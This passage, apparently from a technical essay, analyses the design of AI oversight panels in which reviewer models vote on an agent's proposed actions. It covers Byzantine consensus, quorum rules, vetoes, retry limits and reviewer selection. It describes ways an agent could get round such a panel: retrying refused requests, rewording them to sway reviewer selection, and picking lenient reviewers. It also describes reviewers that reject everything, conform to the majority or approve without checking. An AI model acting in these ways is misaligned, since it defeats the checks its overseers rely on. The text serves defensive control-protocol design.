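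Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, simulated delays in two leader-based systems. One keeps the same leader for up to three rounds of debate, and the other changes leaders after every failed round. In the worst case, where all the Byzantine leaders come first, the time to reach consensus rose almost in proportion to their number.

Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Several worker models write answers at the same time, and a group of evaluator models scores every answer on five criteria. For each answer, the system calculates the geometric median of the evaluators' scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of extreme scores can move this point only a limited distance. The answer with the highest resulting score wins. In the simulation, the process took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents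 were Byzantine.

The design gives up some protection in return. Jo assumes that messages always arrive within a known time and that most agents in each group are honest. If the network is slower than assumed, the design's guarantees no longer hold, whereas protocols designed for partial synchrony stay safe and merely wait. Leaderless selection also takes more work. Seven reviewers scoring seven plans make 49 assessments, compared with seven for each plan a leader proposes.

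Choosing the highest-scoring answer got 71 of 100 exam questions right. Jo estimated 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. These estimates probably exaggerate the advantage of choosing by score, because they assume that the leader proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass.

The best of several answers can also be bad. In an example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer until there were seven Byzantine evaluators. But even with only one Byzantine evaluator, it ranked a wrong answer well above a correct one. A panel can use this method to choose a plan quickly, but the plan should then need five approvals like any other request.

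### Quorums that reward staying away

Voting rules can also give reviewers a reason to stall the panel. Under Article 75 of Italy's constitution, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part. Opponents of repeal may therefore do better by staying at home than by voting no, which voting theorists call a "no-show paradox". In 2005, after Catholic bishops had urged people not to vote, a referendum on fertility treatment failed because only about a quarter of the electorate took part.

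The same can happen on a panel that approves by a majority of the votes cast but requires at least five votes. Suppose four reviewers support the deletion and three oppose it. If all seven vote, the deletion passes by four to three. If the three opponents stay silent, only four votes are cast, so the gate refuses the deletion. The log then shows three missing answers and omits the opponents' reasons for concern.

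A fixed threshold removes this reward, because silence and rejection have the same effect on the number of approvals. An opponent loses nothing by voting and giving a reason. How much liveness the panel loses depends on the threshold. The table assumes that each reviewer independently errs 10% of the time and fails to answer 20% of the time.

| Rule | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
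| Majority of votes cast, at least five votes | 0.34% | 15.7% |
| Four approvals out of seven | 0.12% | 10.2% |
| Five approvals out of seven | 0.01% | 30.8% |

Replacing the quorum with a threshold of four improves both figures. It refuses fewer acceptable requests because the quorum rule blocks a request even when the vote is four to none in favor. A threshold of five greatly reduces liveness when so many votes are missing.

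A fixed threshold gives reviewers no reason to answer. The operator can track how often each reviewer is silent and replace the least responsive, but the panel may be short a member while the operator tests a substitute.

These rules work as intended only if reviewers judge one action at a time. In that case, a reviewer who wants the action to run can never help it by rejecting it. With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a deterministic voting rule can produce any of the outcomes and is not a dictatorship, some voter will sometimes gain by misstating a preference. For example, suppose the panel chooses between deleting, compressing and moving files, and the option with the most votes wins. A reviewer who prefers compression may vote for moving the files to prevent their deletion.

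Submitting one plan at a time avoids this problem but takes more rounds. Reviewers may also reject an acceptable plan, hoping for a better one. The operator can reduce that risk by asking whether each plan is acceptable rather than whether it is the best, although the gate can't check which question a reviewer answered.

### One reviewer who can block everything

A single reviewer with a veto can stop every acceptable request. He and Yu limit this power by having the control system set the confidence score a veto needs, based partly on the reviewer's past accuracy. A reviewer who rejected everything could therefore lose the power to block, but only after people had judged many of those rejections wrong.

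Random assignment limits the damage in the meantime. Suppose a company has ten backup specialists, one of whom rejects everything. If the gate draws one specialist at random for each request, that specialist blocks about a tenth of acceptable requests instead of all of them. Drawing another specialist after a rejection would help those requests, but it would also give harmful requests a second chance.

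A safer rule is to send the veto and its stated reason to two other specialists, chosen at random, and lift it only if both find the reason wrong. If these two each err 10% of the time, independently of each other, they lift 81% of wrongful vetoes and 1% of correct ones. The specialist who rejects everything then permanently blocks only 1.9% of acceptable requests. However, every veto needs an extra review, and 19% of wrongful vetoes still stand.

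### Asking again

A refusal protects less if the agent can try again. Even if the panel approves a harmful request only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 39%. Retries also help acceptable requests, but almost all of the benefit comes from the second attempt. The table is based on a 7% chance that the panel wrongly refuses an acceptable request on each attempt.

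| Attempts allowed | Harmful action approved at least once | Acceptable action never approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 39% | under 0.001% |

A limit of two attempts therefore reduces liveness only slightly if errors are independent. But errors are often not independent. If something in the request misleads the reviewers, they may make the same mistake every time. In the extreme case, 50 attempts at a harmful action would be no more likely to succeed than one, and a wrongly refused request would be refused again. The limit is useful either way, because two attempts with a 1% risk each can never have a combined risk above 2%.

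The limit must apply to the effect of an action, such as deleting a particular set of files. The digital fingerprint that He and Yu use to tie votes to a request changes with every edit, so it can identify only exact repeats. Grouping requests by effect can reduce liveness, since the gate may count a properly corrected request as another attempt.

To limit that drawback, the gate can store each refusal with the condition that would lift it. If reviewers refused the deletion because nobody had tested the other snapshot, a successful test restore should reopen the request, but an unrelated change should not. Approvals have to expire when the state counter advances, but if refusals expired too, the agent could get a fresh vote whenever anything changed. An outdated refusal still blocks a good action until somebody shows that the reason for it no longer applies.

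If a request failed only because votes were missing, and the other verdicts are still current, the gate can use the mildest fallback described earlier, which resends the request only to the reviewers that did not vote. If the last permitted attempt also fails, a person can decide, although this adds to a queue that may already be full.

### Who chooses the reviewers?

A proposer that can influence who reviews its request can benefit from choosing lenient reviewers. Random assignment removes that choice. Suppose three of the 21 reviewers in a pool are Byzantine, and a panel of seven can tolerate two. A random panel includes all three only 2.6% of the time.

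But if every resubmission gets a new panel, there is a 41% chance that at least one of 20 panels includes all three. The same seven reviewers should therefore handle a repeated request, and the gate should replace only members that have failed. This reduces liveness somewhat, because a good request that draws an unusually strict panel can't get a different one.

The proposer must not be able to predict or influence the draw. In He and Yu's selection procedure, the number that breaks ties between reviewers depends on the request, so rewording the request can change who reviews it. The operator can prevent this by adding a random value that nobody learns until the request is final. The gate records the value so auditors can repeat the calculation. Generating the value adds a step that can fail, particularly if several machines generate it together and one withholds its part.

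### When it pays to do what the others do

Most consensus protocols assume that non-faulty members will follow the rules. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021) examines what happens if those members follow their own interests instead. In the model, a randomly chosen leader sends a proposal to the other members, who can forward it to one another. Each member then decides whether to commit. A self-interested member that commits receives a reward R if all the other self-interested members commit, and incurs a penalty c if they don't. A member that doesn't commit receives nothing. The remaining members are Byzantine, and the self-interested members assume the worst about what they will do.

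In this model, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to commit. If a member expects the others to hold back, committing alone would only bring the penalty. An equilibrium with consensus also requires a large enough reward. In the simplest case, where every message arrives, a leader is self-interested with probability (n − f)/n and Byzantine with probability f/n, where f of the n members are Byzantine. Committing is worthwhile only if

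(n − f)R ≥ fc.

If one member in seven is Byzantine, for example, the reward must be at least a sixth of the penalty.

This equilibrium breaks down if each message has even a small chance of getting lost. Halaburda and colleagues find other equilibria that survive message loss, in which the leader may deliberately leave some members out. Members who hear nothing directly then have less reason to suspect the leader. With one member in seven Byzantine and moderate message loss, the reward must now be at least a third of the penalty.

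A shared network fault is much worse. If there is a 1% chance that the whole network is losing a few percent of its messages, their formula requires a reward of at least 33 times the penalty. Members who receive unusually few messages suspect a Byzantine leader and don't commit. The rest know this could happen, and because success requires all of them to commit, they don't commit either.

An oversight panel avoids much of this problem, because a reviewer's approval does no harm if too few others approve. But an operator can recreate the problem by scoring reviewers on whether they agree with the majority. A reviewer that expects the others to reject then scores best by rejecting too, whatever the evidence. Even models with no interests of their own could come to behave this way if the operator trains or selects them by that score.

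Scoring each reviewer against the right answer removes the reward for conformity. Suppose a reviewer gains R points for approving an acceptable request, loses c points for approving a harmful one, and gets nothing for rejecting. Its expected score is highest if it approves whenever the probability of harm is below R / (R + c). As shown earlier, the operator's limit is D / (D + H), where D is the loss from delay and H is the harm from a wrong approval. The two limits match if R/c equals D/H. If the operator only punishes harmful approvals, R is zero, and a reviewer maximising its score will reject everything.

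The operator often can't tell whether a refused action would have been harmless, so this kind of scoring needs test requests with known answers. These tests can also expose reviewers that don't do the work. Halaburda and colleagues describe a model by Amoussou-Guenou and others in which checking a message takes effort. Each member is then tempted to leave the checking to the others, and the system can stall because nobody acts.

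A reviewer on the backup panel could be equally tempted to approve without looking. If each of the other six independently errs 10% of the time, a single reviewer's verdict decides the outcome of only about one harmful request in 820, so results alone would rarely reveal the neglect. Test requests can reveal it if reviewers can't tell them from real ones, but they take up reviewing time. If one request in ten is a test, a panel already working at full capacity has to leave a tenth of its real requests waiting.
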